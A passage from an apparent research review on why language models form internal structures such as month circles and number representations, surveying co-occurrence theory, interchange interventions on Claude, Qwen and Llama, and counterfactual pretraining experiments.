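Prieto and colleagues obtained a month circle without assuming any symmetry. They used the 10,000 most frequent words in WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, excluding function words such as "the". For each run of 20 lines or paragraphs, they recorded which of these words appeared, ignoring order and counts. This gave 1,621,198 training examples.

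One version of the autoencoder they trained on these lists compressed the 10,000 yes-or-no values into 1,000 numbers and then reconstructed them. Its directions for the twelve months formed a circle in calendar order, even though its task didn't involve predicting the next word or calculating dates. A linear readout of which months were present explained 98% of the variance ($R^2 = 0.98$), although no two months' directions were at right angles.

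The overlaps even helped the network reconstruct some words. When "Christmas" was the only word in the input, the network reconstructed it with a value of about 0.2 instead of 1. In 81% of the held-out passages containing "Christmas", the other words brought the value closer to 1.

As Prieto and colleagues gave the network more dimensions, the circle of months faded and the months' directions moved closer to being at right angles to each other. At the same sizes, the Roman numerals from I to X still lay in order. A test with twelve artificial features, correlated in a ring, shows how the arrangement changes in stages. With up to five dimensions, the network arranged the features in a circle. With six to ten, it placed them in pairs pointing in opposite directions, and with twelve, it gave each feature its own direction.

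Weight decay, a common training penalty on large weights, has the opposite effect. Giving each of 10,000 words its own direction of length 1 takes a total squared length of 10,000, while projecting them all onto 1,000 shared directions takes only 1,000. Groups of related words stayed together in larger networks with weight decay than without it.

In Karkada and colleagues' theory, by contrast, extra dimensions do not destroy the circle as long as the table is intact. Word2vec is trained to make dot products match associations, and January remains associated with February however many dimensions there are. The autoencoder is trained to reconstruct which words are present, and separate directions are ideal for that once there are enough dimensions. So even a structure that we can derive from co-occurrence depends partly on the training objective.

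### What a match leaves open

The derivation shows that co-occurrence is enough to produce a month circle without calendar arithmetic. Co-occurrence and task demand could still both have contributed in Gemma.

The two causes are also hard to separate here because the co-occurrences reflect the real calendar. Texts mention January near February because the events they describe happen close together in time. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) argues more generally that representations learned from co-occurrence can mirror the structure of the world, at least in limited domains such as space and colour. Tracking that structure can help a model predict text. After a passage about snow and skiing, a model that has inferred the season can give "January" a higher probability than "July". The latent variable $t$ is thus both a compact description of the counts and useful for prediction. The deletion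 test cannot separate these two explanations, because it leaves the seasonal words in place, so inferring the season is still useful.

Experiments on artificial networks have given conflicting results on whether local associations are enough by themselves. In *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2025) trained transformers to memorize the links of a graph one at a time. A lookup table could have stored these links, but the embeddings also reflected distances between points that had never appeared together. This happened even when the models weren't trained on longer paths and had no shortage of dimensions. In a simplified model, Noroozizadeh and colleagues traced it to ordinary training's tendency to favour the leading eigenvectors.

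Reddy, Manohar and Turlapaty (2026), in *When Does Geometry Emerge from Memorization in Transformers?*, found no such geometry in transformers trained on a one-way ring of 60 points. The transformers learned perfectly which point came next, but the rank correlation between distances in the embeddings and distances along the ring was only 0.038. Even a perfect circle would match the ring distances poorly, because the point just behind any given point is 59 steps away. However, the plotted embeddings also looked like scattered clouds. On a graph with mostly local two-way links and a few random shortcuts, the correlation was 0.63.

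The eigenvector calculation suggests one reason for the difference. If each point has a single successor and no other associations, every wave around the ring has an eigenvalue of the same size, so no slow wave stands out. Months in text are associated with several neighbours, most strongly with the nearest, which gives slow waves larger eigenvalues. But Reddy and colleagues attribute the missing geometry to tasks in which many points are interchangeable, so that many different arrangements solve the task equally well. They also trained on two-way versions of their graphs and do not consider direction the main cause.

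### What averages over a corpus miss

A co-occurrence table has one row for each word, so it merges the month of May with the verb "may". Gemma has the same problem when its prompt is just the name of the month, and "May" stays out of place in every layer. With the prompt "The month of the year is May", the distortion fades from layer to layer and the arrangement of the months becomes closer to a circle. The table cannot account for this correction, which depends on the sentence.

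Places can also be located this way. *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2023) used linear probes to read the latitude and longitude of places around the world from Llama 2, with an $R^2$ of up to 0.91. *World Properties without World Models* (Barenholtz, 2026) ran the same test with static embeddings, which give each word one fixed vector. It averaged the vectors of the words in each place name and got an $R^2$ of 0.50 to 0.59. Most of the language model's advantage was in putting places in the right country.

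Barenholtz also tried static vectors for whole Wikipedia entries, which do not confuse places that share a word in their names. These vectors did as well as the language model Pythia-2.8B. Much of what the deep network adds is therefore the ability to identify which place a name refers to. Once the place is identified, fixed associations can supply much of the map.

Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026), in *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, measured more directly what an average can capture. For each attention head, they recorded how much attention a token such as "October" pays, on average over a corpus, to every other common token. They call this table of averages the head's mean field. They then started from the embeddings of the 1,000 most frequent tokens and calculated their passage through the network, using the averages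 in place of real attention. The table compares the results with the true average hidden state of each token, by cosine similarity averaged over the layers:

| Used in place of attention | GPT-2 | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|
| Average attention | 0.907 | 0.830 |
| Co-occurrence counts | 0.834 | 0.724 |
| Nothing (each token on its own) | 0.797 | 0.686 |

Co-occurrence comes fairly close to average attention, but it improves on running each token alone by only about 0.04. The 0.834 also doesn't measure co-occurrence by itself, because the embeddings and MLPs still come from the trained model.

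Average hidden states are also easier to approximate than the hidden states for real text. When Adler and colleagues substituted the mean field while the models read ordinary web text, the loss rose by 2.36 nats in both models, equivalent to giving the right token less than a tenth of its former probability. On prompts that demonstrate a task with a few examples, the loss rose by 9.9 nats in GPT-2 and 18 in Gemma.

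Adler and colleagues replaced attention with the mean field in saved copies of three Pythia models, with 160 million to 12 billion parameters. Up to about step 100 of training, this barely changed the loss, although the loss had already fallen by more than 3 nats. The mean field ignores word order, so at this stage the models' predictions depended on which tokens were present and not on their order. *How Do Transformers Learn to Associate Tokens* (2026) reports a matching result for the weights, which closely follow formulas built from corpus statistics early in training.

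In all three models, the gap appeared around step 128 and widened sharply between steps 1,000 and 2,000, when induction heads form. These heads find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict the token that followed it. A theory based on co-occurrence should therefore describe a model best early in training, and a month circle could form then and persist after the model has learned to use context. Adler and colleagues did not track the month circle, so their results do not show when it appears. By the end of training, the three models had similar losses with the mean field, but the larger ones had lower losses with real attention, so their advantage came from processing that depends on context.

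## Testing whether the model uses the structure

Co-occurrence can lead a model to represent the months as a circle, but finding the circle does not show whether the model's predictions depend on it. Researchers test this with causal interventions, in which they change part of the model's internal state while it processes a prompt and check whether the output changes as they predicted. For example, Shao and colleagues switched off neurons that favour the digit 1, and Cacioli pushed hidden states towards larger numbers.

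### Swapping part of a hidden state

An experimenter can also replace part of a hidden state with its value from another prompt, instead of deleting it. Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues (2026) used such swaps in *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* to study how Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct picks the larger of two numbers. For example, the model answers 10 when asked for the maximum of 3 and 10. An experimenter can then run it on 60 and 10, and copy the part of 60's hidden state that seems to encode size into the run with 3 and 10, replacing the matching part for 3.

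If the copied part carries the number itself to the output, the model should answer 60. If the model uses the copied part only to work out which position holds the larger number, and then looks up the number in that position, it should answer 3. The model answers 3. Both answers differ from the original 10, so checking only for a change would not have distinguished the two hypotheses. The experimenter therefore needs to predict a specific answer under each hypothesis before running the experiment.

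Interchange-intervention accuracy is the share of swaps after which the model gives the predicted output. Hindupur and colleagues predicted that, after a swap, the model would choose the position that now seemed to hold the larger number. It did so in 94% of test pairs when they swapped a single direction at the first number.

To swap only some directions, write them as the columns of a matrix $R$, each of length 1 and at right angles to the others. The new hidden state is

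$$h' = h + RR^\top(h_{\text{source}} - h),$$

where $h$ comes from the original prompt and $h_{\text{source}}$ from the other one. If $h = (2, 5)$, $h_{\text{source}} = (7, 1)$ and $R$ contains only the first coordinate's direction, the result is $(7, 5)$.

The experimenter can use the directions in which the hidden states vary most, or search for directions that make the swaps work. A common search method, distributed alignment search, adjusts $R$ by gradient descent and leaves the model's weights unchanged. Because it optimizes for successful swaps, the directions it finds need to be tested on new examples. With 16 training examples, one of Hindupur and colleagues' searches reached 100% accuracy on those examples but only 69% on new ones, so they used 128.

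Pushing the hidden states far enough in almost any direction might change the model's answer, so random directions are needed for comparison. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) compared the effect of each chosen direction with the effects of 100 others. Half were random directions within the space where the hidden states vary most, and half were differences between the average hidden states of random groups of texts. Random directions from the whole space would be a weaker comparison, because hidden states hardly vary along most of them.

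A successful swap shows that the swapped part is sufficient to control the output. Removing the part tests whether it is necessary, but other components may compensate, so a model can keep working without a part it normally uses.

### A curve that decides where lines break

Emails, source code and court rulings often have lines of limited width. To predict a line break, a model has to count the characters in the current line, infer the maximum width from earlier lines and check whether the next word fits. It also has to work out how many characters each token contains, since the input does not include this. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) investigated how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku does this. In the paper's main example, lines are at most 50 characters wide and the current one has 42. The next word, "aluminum", would add ten characters, including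 a space and a full stop, so the model predicts a line break.

Gurnee and colleagues averaged the hidden states after an early layer for each count from 1 to 150. The averages lay along a twisting curve, and it took six dimensions to capture 95% of their variance. A linear probe could still recover the count almost perfectly ($R^2 = 0.985$), so a probe's accuracy alone doesn't show that a model represents counts along a straight line.

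To test whether the model uses this curve, they first removed its main dimensions. The loss rose substantially only when the next token was a line break, and removing the same number of random dimensions served as the comparison. They then changed the apparent count in the example from 42 to another value $c$, by subtracting the average hidden state for 42 and adding the average for $c$:

$$h' = h - \mu_{42} + \mu_c.$$

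Making this change within the six dimensions was enough to change whether the model broke the line.

The curvature matters for the next step, in which attention heads compare the current count with the line width. Attention scores are dot products, and certain heads rotate the curve of counts so that each count lines up with a slightly larger width. A simplified version with a circle shows why this helps. Put count $i$ and width $k$ at angles $\theta i$ and $\theta k$, and turn the count forward by $8\theta$. The dot product is

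$$\cos(\theta(i + 8 - k)),$$

which peaks when eight characters remain, whatever the width (as long as all the values fit on less than one turn of the circle). On a straight line, the dot product would just be proportional to $i \times k$. A count of 42 with a width of 50 and a count of 30 with a width of 70 both give 2,100, although 8 characters remain in one case and 40 in the other.

In the model's hidden states, the directions for matching counts and widths had a cosine similarity of at most about 0.25. After one of these heads transformed them, the similarity was close to 1 for widths slightly larger than the count. A random head in the same layer produced almost no such pattern. One head could not distinguish 5 remaining characters from 17, but several heads with different offsets could together.

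This account led Gurnee and colleagues to a further test using the string "@@", which marks positions in a common format for listing code changes. Some of the heads that normally attend to the previous line break also attend to "@@". When the researchers inserted it into the aluminum example without changing the line length, it drew attention away from the line break and disrupted the prediction. They also tried 180 two-character strings. Most had a moderate effect, but a few, mainly ones found in code, had a large one. Strings that drew more attention from the counting heads tended to change the prediction more.

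Task demand is a plausible origin for this curve. No token stands for "42 characters so far", so the curve can't directly copy a token count or pair count. Michaud and colleagues also found a group of such line breaks among the skills of a model with only 70 million parameters, so they are evidently common enough for small models to learn to predict them. This demand exists only if the text contains lines of limited width, so training a model on the same text without such lines would test the explanation directly.

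### Comparing numbers along single directions

Qwen's hidden states for numbers are curved too, but Hindupur and colleagues found that the model compares numbers mostly along single directions. By layer 13 of 28, the size of the first number lies along one direction. An attention head in layer 14 copies it to the position of the second number, where the hidden state then contains the sum

$$v_1 f_1(y_1) + v_2 f_2(y_2).$$

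Here $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the two numbers, $v_1$ and $v_2$ are directions, and $f_1$ and $f_2$ convert each number into a position along its direction. The directions are nearly at right angles, with a cosine of −0.08, so each pair of numbers is a point on a plane. A straight line across the plane separates the pairs in which the first number is larger from the rest. Moving the hidden state within this plane changed the model's answer in the expected way, even though the plane has only 2 of the hidden state's 3,584 dimensions.

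The MLPs in layers 14 and 15 perform the comparison. Some neurons in layer 14 respond only to certain ranges, for example when one number is larger and both are small. Neurons in layer 15 combine these partial results over the whole range. When Hindupur and colleagues held 12 of these neurons at their original values during a swap, the swap became much less effective.

The model does not always use the directions of greatest variance. Hindupur and colleagues started with those directions and searched for others when these had little effect on the answer, as they had to for the first number. A plot of the directions of greatest variance would therefore have been a poor guide to how the model compares numbers.

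Hindupur and colleagues used pairs of numbers in their swaps that differed by at least 10 and had different first digits, so a rough sense of size is enough to answer correctly. Qwen also answers correctly for pairs like 47 and 48, but the swaps do not show that a single direction per number is enough for those pairs. The evidence is also weaker for three numbers, because swaps rarely changed the answer outright. Hindupur and colleagues instead measured how far the swaps shifted the scores of the possible answers.

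Claude's line breaking and Qwen's comparisons require different things of a representation. To break lines, a model has to detect that a few characters remain, across many character counts and line widths, whereas finding a maximum only requires it to determine which side of a boundary an input falls on. Claude's last step is closer to Qwen's method. It represents the remaining characters and the length of the next word along nearly perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary can separate words that fit from words that do not. Whether a model uses curvature can therefore depend on the step of the computation as well as the concept.

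### Adding months in base ten

In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) tested whether Llama 3.1 8B does calendar sums by rotating its circle of months. They asked the model questions such as "What month is six months after August?" with offsets of up to 24 months.

The model's errors were already evidence against rotation. With the months numbered 1 to 12, the model was right every time the sum of the month and the offset was at most 12, but only 55% of the time when it was larger. If the model rotated around a circle, four months after November should be no harder to find than four months after January. Accuracy also depended on the wording. For offsets of up to 12 months, the model got 81% of the plain questions right but only 19% of questions about when a pregnant woman would give birth.

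Feucht and colleagues used swaps to find where the model combines the month with the offset. Just before the MLP in layer 18, they could change either one separately at the last token, with success rates of 93% for the month and 98% for the offset. Just after the MLP, the success rate for the month fell by about 80 percentage points, but they could now swap the result. They found no reliable circle of months at the last token at that stage, and one appeared only in layers 22 to 25.

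To see what form the result takes in layer 18, the researchers copied it between questions about months and ordinary sums. When they copied it from "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer February, the month that 14 corresponds to. When they copied it from the question about August into a sum, the model tended to answer 14. Over 60% of copies in this direction produced the predicted sum or, oddly, that sum plus 100, and none produced a month. Questions with sums of 3 and 15 both have the answer March, but copying their results into a sum gave different numbers, a difference that a rotation around a circle of twelve months would have lost.

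The model sometimes answered wrongly because it added the numbers correctly but failed to convert the sum into a month. For example, it failed to say what month comes twenty months after October, but swaps showed that it had often reached the correct sum, 30.

The sums rely on the waves familiar from number embeddings. Feucht and colleagues trained probes on ordinary addition to find waves with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, then used the probes to alter the waves in questions about months. Changing the sum from 7 to 6, for instance, should turn July into June. This worked on average, but only after they made the waves ten times as strong, and it largely failed for some questions, such as three months after January. Later layers evidently rely on more than the waves in this layer.

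Just 28 neurons, about 0.2% of the MLP in layer 18, do most of its work in these tasks. The table shows the accuracy in percent when Feucht and colleagues switched off these neurons or all the others in that MLP:

| Task | Model unchanged | 28 neurons off | All others off | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sums of numbers up to 100 | 94.6 | 24.1 | 86.4 | 0.5 |
| Months, offsets 1–12 | 81.3 | 36.8 | 77.8 | 8.3 |
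| Weekdays, offsets 1–7 | 91.8 | 40.8 | 89.8 | 14.3 |
| Hours, offsets 1–24 | 93.1 | 50.7 | 80.6 | 4.2 |

The neurons fall into groups that each handle one period. Two neurons track whether the sum is odd or even, and switching off only these two shifted probability to neighbouring answers with the wrong parity. This is good evidence that the model uses the wave of period 2 to get the parity right. The account is less complete for weekdays, because the model seems to number them in an unusual way that Feucht and colleagues could not explain.

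The month circle in this model probably does not exist to add months by rotation. Co-occurrence is therefore the better-supported explanation of its shape, but the circle could still be useful. The model has to convert August to 8 before it adds and 14 to February afterwards, and the circle could play a part in either conversion. Feucht and colleagues did not examine how the model makes the second one. They also tested only forward addition, not questions such as how many months lie between July and September.

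### A present use need not be the original cause

The 28 neurons help with calendar questions, but they probably didn't form for that reason. All 16 neurons that Feucht and colleagues identified for months are also among the 28 for ordinary sums, which suggests that the model reuses a general mechanism for addition. The waves in GPT-2 XL are a clearer case of later use, because they existed before the model was trained on addition.

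The biologists Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin made this distinction in 1979 with an example from architecture. When a dome rests on round arches, tapering triangular spaces called spandrels remain between the arches. The spandrels of St Mark's in Venice are a by-product of its arches, although the mosaics in them fit so well that the spaces seem to have been made for them. Gould and Lewontin argued that biologists too readily assume that a trait evolved for its current use.

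Unlike a finished building, a structure in a model can keep changing after it first appears, because training continues to update the weights. If a by-product of round numbers starts to help with addition, further training can preserve and sharpen it. An intervention on the finished model may therefore help explain why a structure persists or how strong it is, even if it cannot explain why the structure first appeared. Repeating the intervention on copies saved during training would show whether the structure came before its use, but it would not identify the cause, because the structure could have formed early for another task that nobody tested.

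Task demand can also produce a circle without help from uneven frequencies. Hwang and Park (2026), in *Intrinsic Task Symmetry Drives Generalization in Algorithmic Tasks*, trained small networks on problems such as addition modulo $p$, in which numbers wrap around as hours do on a clock. They attribute the resulting shape to the rules of the task, mainly that

$$x + y = y + x \quad\text{and}\quad (x + y) + z = x + (y + z).$$

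The networks first memorized the training examples. Their predictions then became more consistent with these rules, and they began to solve new examples. Finally, as the representations shrank to fewer dimensions, the numbers formed a clear closed curve. Adding a penalty for breaking the rules made the networks generalize faster, up to a hundred times faster in one setting.

The experiments are good evidence that learning the rules helps a network generalize. The mathematical argument about shape is weaker. Hwang and Park prove that numbers arranged to obey the rules form a closed helix, but they assume that the numbers lie on a continuous closed loop. Also, if a network can already add new pairs of numbers before its circle is clearly visible, the visible circle may partly result from compressing a working solution.

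Karkada and colleagues derive a circle from a symmetry in co-occurrence counts, while Hwang and Park relate one to symmetries of a task. These circles can look alike, so neither a circle's shape nor a successful swap is enough to identify its origin.

A failed swap is just as easy to overinterpret. Qwen's curved number representations help little when it compares well-separated numbers, but they might help it with addition or with last digits, where a single measure of size is not enough. Showing that a structure is unused would require testing it across the range of text the model predicts and checking that the intervention targeted the right layer and token.

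### Information that does not reach the answer

A model can also represent exactly the information a question asks for and still answer badly. Laubrock studied this with six open base models of 4 to 12 billion parameters and their post-trained versions, which had been trained further to act as assistants. The question was whether a person or an AI had written a German text. Given one text of each kind, a typical linear probe on the hidden states would rank the AI text as more AI-like about 83% of the time for short chat messages, 97% for newspaper passages and over 99% for textbook summaries.

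The models' own answers often scored close to the 50% expected from guessing, and some scored well below it. On newspaper passages, the post-trained Qwen3 8B ranked the AI text as more AI-like only about 24% of the time. A general tendency to answer "human" cannot explain this, because it would shift every text's score equally and leave their order unchanged. The features that distinguished the texts must have pushed the answer the wrong way.

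A classifier based on word frequencies did at least as well as the probes, so the probes' success did not require a deep understanding of authorship. The information was in the wording, and the models retained it but did not use it correctly.

On average, post-training made the answers worse. To find out where in the network this happened, Laubrock copied hidden states between the base version of the model Apertus and a version fine-tuned on example conversations. On the textbook summaries, the base version ranked about 62% of pairs correctly and the fine-tuned one 49%. Halfway through the network, copying the base version's states for the text into the fine-tuned version did not help, but copying the base version's states for the question and answer cue after the text raised the figure to 61%. At this depth, the two versions therefore differed in how they used the text to answer the question.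 In earlier layers, the states for the text also contributed to the difference.

Post-training can have the opposite effect. In every model, probes almost perfectly separated true from false negated statements, such as one saying that a city is not in China. Several base models still answered badly when asked whether such statements were true, and post-training fixed their answers.

Laubrock also varied the training data, training the base version of OLMo 2 7B on 20,000 ordinary conversations, either alone or with about 2,000 correctly labelled judgments of news articles. The added judgments improved the model's answers on newspaper passages and textbook summaries but reversed them on chat messages, where the answers followed the features that mark AI-written news. The results of probes on the hidden states of the texts changed little. The small amount of added data had changed how the model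 used information it already represented, so a change in behaviour after retraining does not by itself show that the representation has changed.

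## Retraining on altered text

Interventions on a finished model cannot show why a structure formed, so researchers also change the training text and train a new model on it from random weights. This method is called counterfactual pretraining, though linguists often call it controlled rearing. *Do Language Models Know What Not to Say?* (2026) reports an intervention on GPT-2 but describes retraining as the stronger test of how a model learns something.

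### The procedure

The experimenter chooses one statistic, such as the association between numbers and the words around them, and looks for an alteration that removes it and leaves the rest of the text unchanged. The altered corpus should have as many tokens as the original, so an experimenter who deletes sentences has to add others. The model, tokenizer and optimizer stay the same. Ideally the initial weights and the order of the training examples do too, so that each altered run differs from its unaltered counterpart only in the text. Each comparison also needs several random starts, or seeds.

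Choosing the measurement beforehand also matters. Someone who scrambled the numbers in a corpus and only then looked for a change could truthfully report either that the spikes survived or that the separability vanished.

Most alterations have side effects. An experimenter who rearranges sentences needs a parser to find their grammatical parts, and parsers make mistakes. *Can Language Models Learn Typologically Implausible Languages?* (2025) acknowledges that its artificial languages may have been harder for models to learn only because parser errors made the text noisier. A useful safeguard is to make a second alteration of the same size that should not affect the result, such as deleting the same number of sentences at random.

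### Ten versions of one corpus

Fu and colleagues trained a 300-million-parameter transformer on ten versions of the same 10 billion tokens. Eight versions, including the original, have identical text and differ only in how much of it the model can use at once. Normally, the model can attend to earlier tokens within a sequence of up to 1,024 tokens. In some versions, they cut the sequences into shorter segments and blocked attention across the cuts. They cut either into short windows or midway between numbers, so that each segment contained at most one, two or eight numbers.

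In the other two versions, they changed the numbers themselves. In one, they replaced the numbers in each text, in order, with a run of consecutive numbers from other texts, so a recipe might get the numbers from a football report. In the other, they replaced every number with an independent random draw from all the numbers in the corpus.

| Version | What it takes away | Probe score for period 10 |
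|---|---|---|
| Original | nothing | 85.4 |
| At most eight numbers per segment | some links between numbers | 77.2 |
| Windows of 64 tokens | distant context | 72.0 |
| At most two numbers per segment | most links between numbers | 53.0 |
| Windows of 8 tokens | all but close context | 51.7 |
| Windows of 4 tokens | all but very close context | 47.4 |
| One number per segment | all links between numbers | 45.0 |
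| Windows of 2 tokens | all but the preceding token | 40.6 |
| Number sequences swapped between texts | links between numbers and words | 28.8 |
| Every number redrawn | all links of either kind | about 0 |

The spikes at periods 2, 5 and 10 were nearly identical in all ten versions.

The result for two-token windows is good evidence for a frequency explanation of separability. A model that can use only one preceding token can learn only how often each token follows another. The probe still identified about 47% of last digits, compared with 10% for guessing. Counts of adjacent pairs are therefore enough to produce about half of the original score, and each longer window raises it further.

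The swapped version keeps the order of the numbers but breaks their connection with the words, and the version with one number per segment does roughly the reverse. Both leave some separability, so a model can learn about last digits from words and from other numbers. The scores shouldn't be read as the share each source contributes, though, because isolating the numbers also shortens the context. In a table or a list of dates, a segment with one number may be only a few tokens long, so some of the fall from 85.4 to 45.0 could come from the missing words. One could measure how much by cutting the text into segments of the same lengths without regard to where the numbers fall.

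The survival of the spikes when every number is random has a simple explanation. In these models, the same vector $e(n)$ serves as the embedding of the number $n$ and as its weights in the output layer, so the score for $n$ is the dot product of $e(n)$ with the last hidden state $h$. If all numbers are random draws, the best a model can do is to predict each one in proportion to its overall frequency $p_n$. This requires

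$$h \cdot e(n) = \log p_n + c,$$

where $c$ may differ between contexts but not between numbers. Along the direction $h$, the embeddings have to follow the logarithm of the frequencies, which is higher at round numbers. That produces the spikes, and nothing requires the embeddings to distinguish numbers in any other way.

None of the ten versions changes how common each number is, apart from random variation, so the experiments cannot show whether the spikes depend on uneven frequencies. Drawing every number from 0 to 999 with equal probability would make $\log p_n$ constant, and the spikes should then disappear. Evening out the counts while keeping the arithmetic correct is harder. Replacing 40 with 43 makes any sum that contains it incorrect, so it would probably be better to select documents that even out the counts, as Chan and colleagues did to balance mentions of countries.

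Fu and colleagues also trained two of the finished models further, on addition with six-digit and nine-digit numbers. The model trained on the original text learned both tasks much faster than the model trained on the redrawn text. This fits the idea that separable digits help with addition, but a model can also learn from the original text which numbers are large and which follow one another. The slower model had spent 10 billion tokens on text in which numbers were noise, so it could have been slower for several reasons.

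### Two changes in one

In ordinary text, the context narrows down the next number. A price often ends in 99, and a year in a history book often begins with 19. After the redraw, the probability of a number $n$ is

$$P(n \mid \text{context}) = P(\text{some number} \mid \text{context}) \times p_n.$$

The context still helps the model predict that a number comes next, but not which number, and the number no longer helps it predict the words that follow. The model gains nothing by distinguishing 43 from 47, except in matching how often each appears overall.

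The redraw removes both co-occurrence and any reason to tell numbers apart by context. The probe score should therefore fall to chance whether separable digits come from co-occurrence or from a task demand, so the result cannot support one explanation over the other.

A better control would give the model a reason to tell numbers apart that has nothing to do with their last digits. An experimenter could sort the texts into ten topics and randomly divide the thousand numbers into ten groups, one per topic, each with the same mix of last digits and about the same total frequency. Every number in a text would then be replaced with a random draw from the group for that text's topic. A model that recognizes the topic could rule out nine tenths of the numbers, which would lower its loss by about $\ln 10 \approx 2.3$ nats per number. If a probe could read a number's group but not its last digit,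 we would know that a transformer makes numbers separable by whatever property determines their contexts.

In a second run, the numbers would be grouped by last digit, so that texts on the fourth topic contain only numbers ending in 4. The topics would have to differ in size, because numbers ending in 0 are more common. Such a corpus would contain no sums worth learning, so if the last digits still became separable, co-occurrence would be enough to separate them. Because the link between topic and digit would be far stronger than in real text, the experimenter should also try weaker versions in which only some of the numbers follow the rule.

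Another method is to change the loss and leave the text as it is. Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025) used this method to study the copying of repeated text in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*. They trained a model with a billion parameters on ordinary text but left a token out of the loss if it and the token before it had already occurred as a pair earlier in the sequence, since a model can predict such a token by copying. This excluded 31.7% of tokens, so copying did little to reduce the model's loss, although it processed the same text as a normally trained model. After 5,000 steps, the normally trained model could continue a repeated random sequence 93.7% of the time, while the altered model could do so 13.3% of the time. A third model, trained on the same text with equally many tokens left out of the loss at random, scored 93.5%, so the altered model's failure did not come from having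 fewer tokens to learn from.

The equivalent experiment for numbers would leave out of the loss those numbers that a reference model predicts better when it has access to the other numbers in the passage, and compare this with leaving out other numbers at random. If the last digits stayed just as separable, that separability would not depend on the demand to predict numbers from one another. This method would keep the statistics in the input but would not hold them entirely fixed, because a statistic can affect the weights only through the loss.

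### Removing a construction from the corpus

Before Fu and colleagues applied retraining to numbers, linguists used it to test whether a model can learn a rare construction without encountering it. In *Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena*, Misra and Mahowald (2024) studied phrases like "a beautiful five days", which are odd because "a" normally goes with a singular noun. They removed the 2,448 examples they found in a corpus of 100 million words and repeated other sentences to restore the token count. A model passed a test item if it scored the correct phrase above each of four corrupted versions, such as "a five beautiful days", so guessing would succeed one time in sixteen. Average accuracy over three seeds was about 70% with the construction in the corpus and 47% without it.

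Misra and Mahowald's search may have missed a few examples. To test whether that could explain the 47%, they planted 300 phrases with the wrong word order in another copy of the corpus. If 300 missed examples could teach a model the right order, the planted phrases should have taught it the wrong one, but they had almost no effect. In a further run, they replaced all the examples with phrases like "five beautiful a days". The resulting models did better on the correct order (43%), which they had not been trained on, than on the altered one (37%).

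The models must have learned the construction partly from other sentences. Phrases such as "a few days" and "five miles is a long way" also treat a plural as a single unit. When Misra and Mahowald removed those as well, the models gave the construction a clearly lower score, and removing a large amount of text at random had a smaller effect. The models also learned from a simpler pattern. In the corpus, an adjective follows "a" or "an" about fifteen times as often as a number does, and evening this out also lowered the score.

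*Finding Structure in Language Models* (2024) describes the same approach, called filtered-corpus training, for a wide range of constructions. Removing a construction from the training text usually lowered accuracy only a little, in both LSTMs and transformers.

Yao, Weissweiler and colleagues (2025), in *Both Direct and Indirect Evidence Contribute to Dative Alternation Preferences*, also altered the suspected indirect source of a preference. English speakers can say "gave the dog a bone" or "gave a bone to the dog", and they tend to put the shorter phrase first. Small models trained on 88 million words share this preference. It weakened when the researchers balanced the two forms in the corpus, and disappeared when they switched every example to the other form. But when they removed both forms, the models still preferred to put the shorter phrase first. The preference gradually faded when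 they also rearranged the remaining sentences so that long phrases tended to come first. It had therefore come partly from a general tendency in English to put shorter phrases first, which searching the corpus for "gave" would have missed. Similarly, Karkada and colleagues' month circle remained after the months' shared occurrences were deleted, because seasonal words carried the same pattern.

The way models learn categories helps explain why indirect evidence works. In *Humans and transformer LMs*, Jian and Manning (2026) followed GPT-2 through training and compared its predictions after verbs such as "give", which take a recipient, and verbs such as "walk", which take a destination. The predictions began to differ between the two classes about 50 steps before they differed between verbs within a class. For another pair of classes, both differences appeared at the same time. The model did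 not learn verb by verb and then generalize in either case, although a comparison based on co-occurrence counts showed that order. If a model learns about a whole class at once, it can still learn the same thing from the remaining members when some are removed from the text.

Researchers can now look for indirect evidence without first guessing which sentences provide it. In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) estimated each training sentence's influence on a model's grammatical preferences. For each of 15 grammatical phenomena, they set aside the sentences that contained it, removed the 60,000 most influential of the rest (about 2.5% of the corpus) and retrained the model with the same initial weights and data order. Accuracy fell further than when they removed 60,000 random sentences of similar length and word frequency. This happened for every phenomenon in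 all five models they tested, and the extra loss ranged from 3 to 44 percentage points, with a median of about 12.

### When removing the evidence changes nothing

In *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument*, Yang, Bisazza and colleagues (2026) trained models on 10 to 50 million words of the kinds of language children encounter. They compared corpora with and without sentences that directly demonstrate certain rules, such as how to turn "The man who is tall can swim" into a question. Transformers did better than guessing on all four groups of rules even without such sentences, and including them had no consistent effect.

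Indirect evidence may explain why removing direct evidence had little measured effect, but there are other possible reasons. Direct evidence was already scarce, at about 0.2% of sentences for questions. Accuracy on questions stayed between 53% and 56% with or without that evidence, so the transformers had barely learned the rule and removing the evidence could not lower their accuracy much. For some rules, scores varied by more than ten points between seeds, which could hide a moderate effect.

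A small net change can also hide larger gains and losses. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) removed sentences that link two entities, such as Warsaw and Poland, from a Wikipedia corpus. The share of facts the model got right fell only from 20.5% to 17.3%, a net loss of about 100 facts. But the model lost 261 facts, so it must have gained roughly 160 others. Sindlinger and colleagues attribute such gains to weaker competition from other answers. With Warsaw gone from the text, for example, the model may correctly give "Prague" as the capital of the Czech Republic.

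Removing sentences from the training data sometimes has the opposite of the predicted effect. *Disentangling Statistical Preemption from Entrenchment in Language Models' Avoidance of Overgeneralization* (2026) tests the idea that a learner who sees sentences like "She made the rabbit disappear" learns from them not to say "She disappeared the rabbit". If so, removing the first kind of sentence should make the second more likely under the model. Its probability fell instead, which suggests that the model had been learning from the removed sentences that the two patterns are similar.

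Even a reliable null result shows only that the model could form the structure without the removed statistic, given the rest of the text. The statistic may still be enough to produce the structure by itself. When either of two sources is enough, researchers have to remove both to see an effect, as Misra and Mahowald did when they removed the related phrases too. A null result also doesn't support task demand until someone has ruled out indirect statistics.

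### Cost, size and the limits of small models

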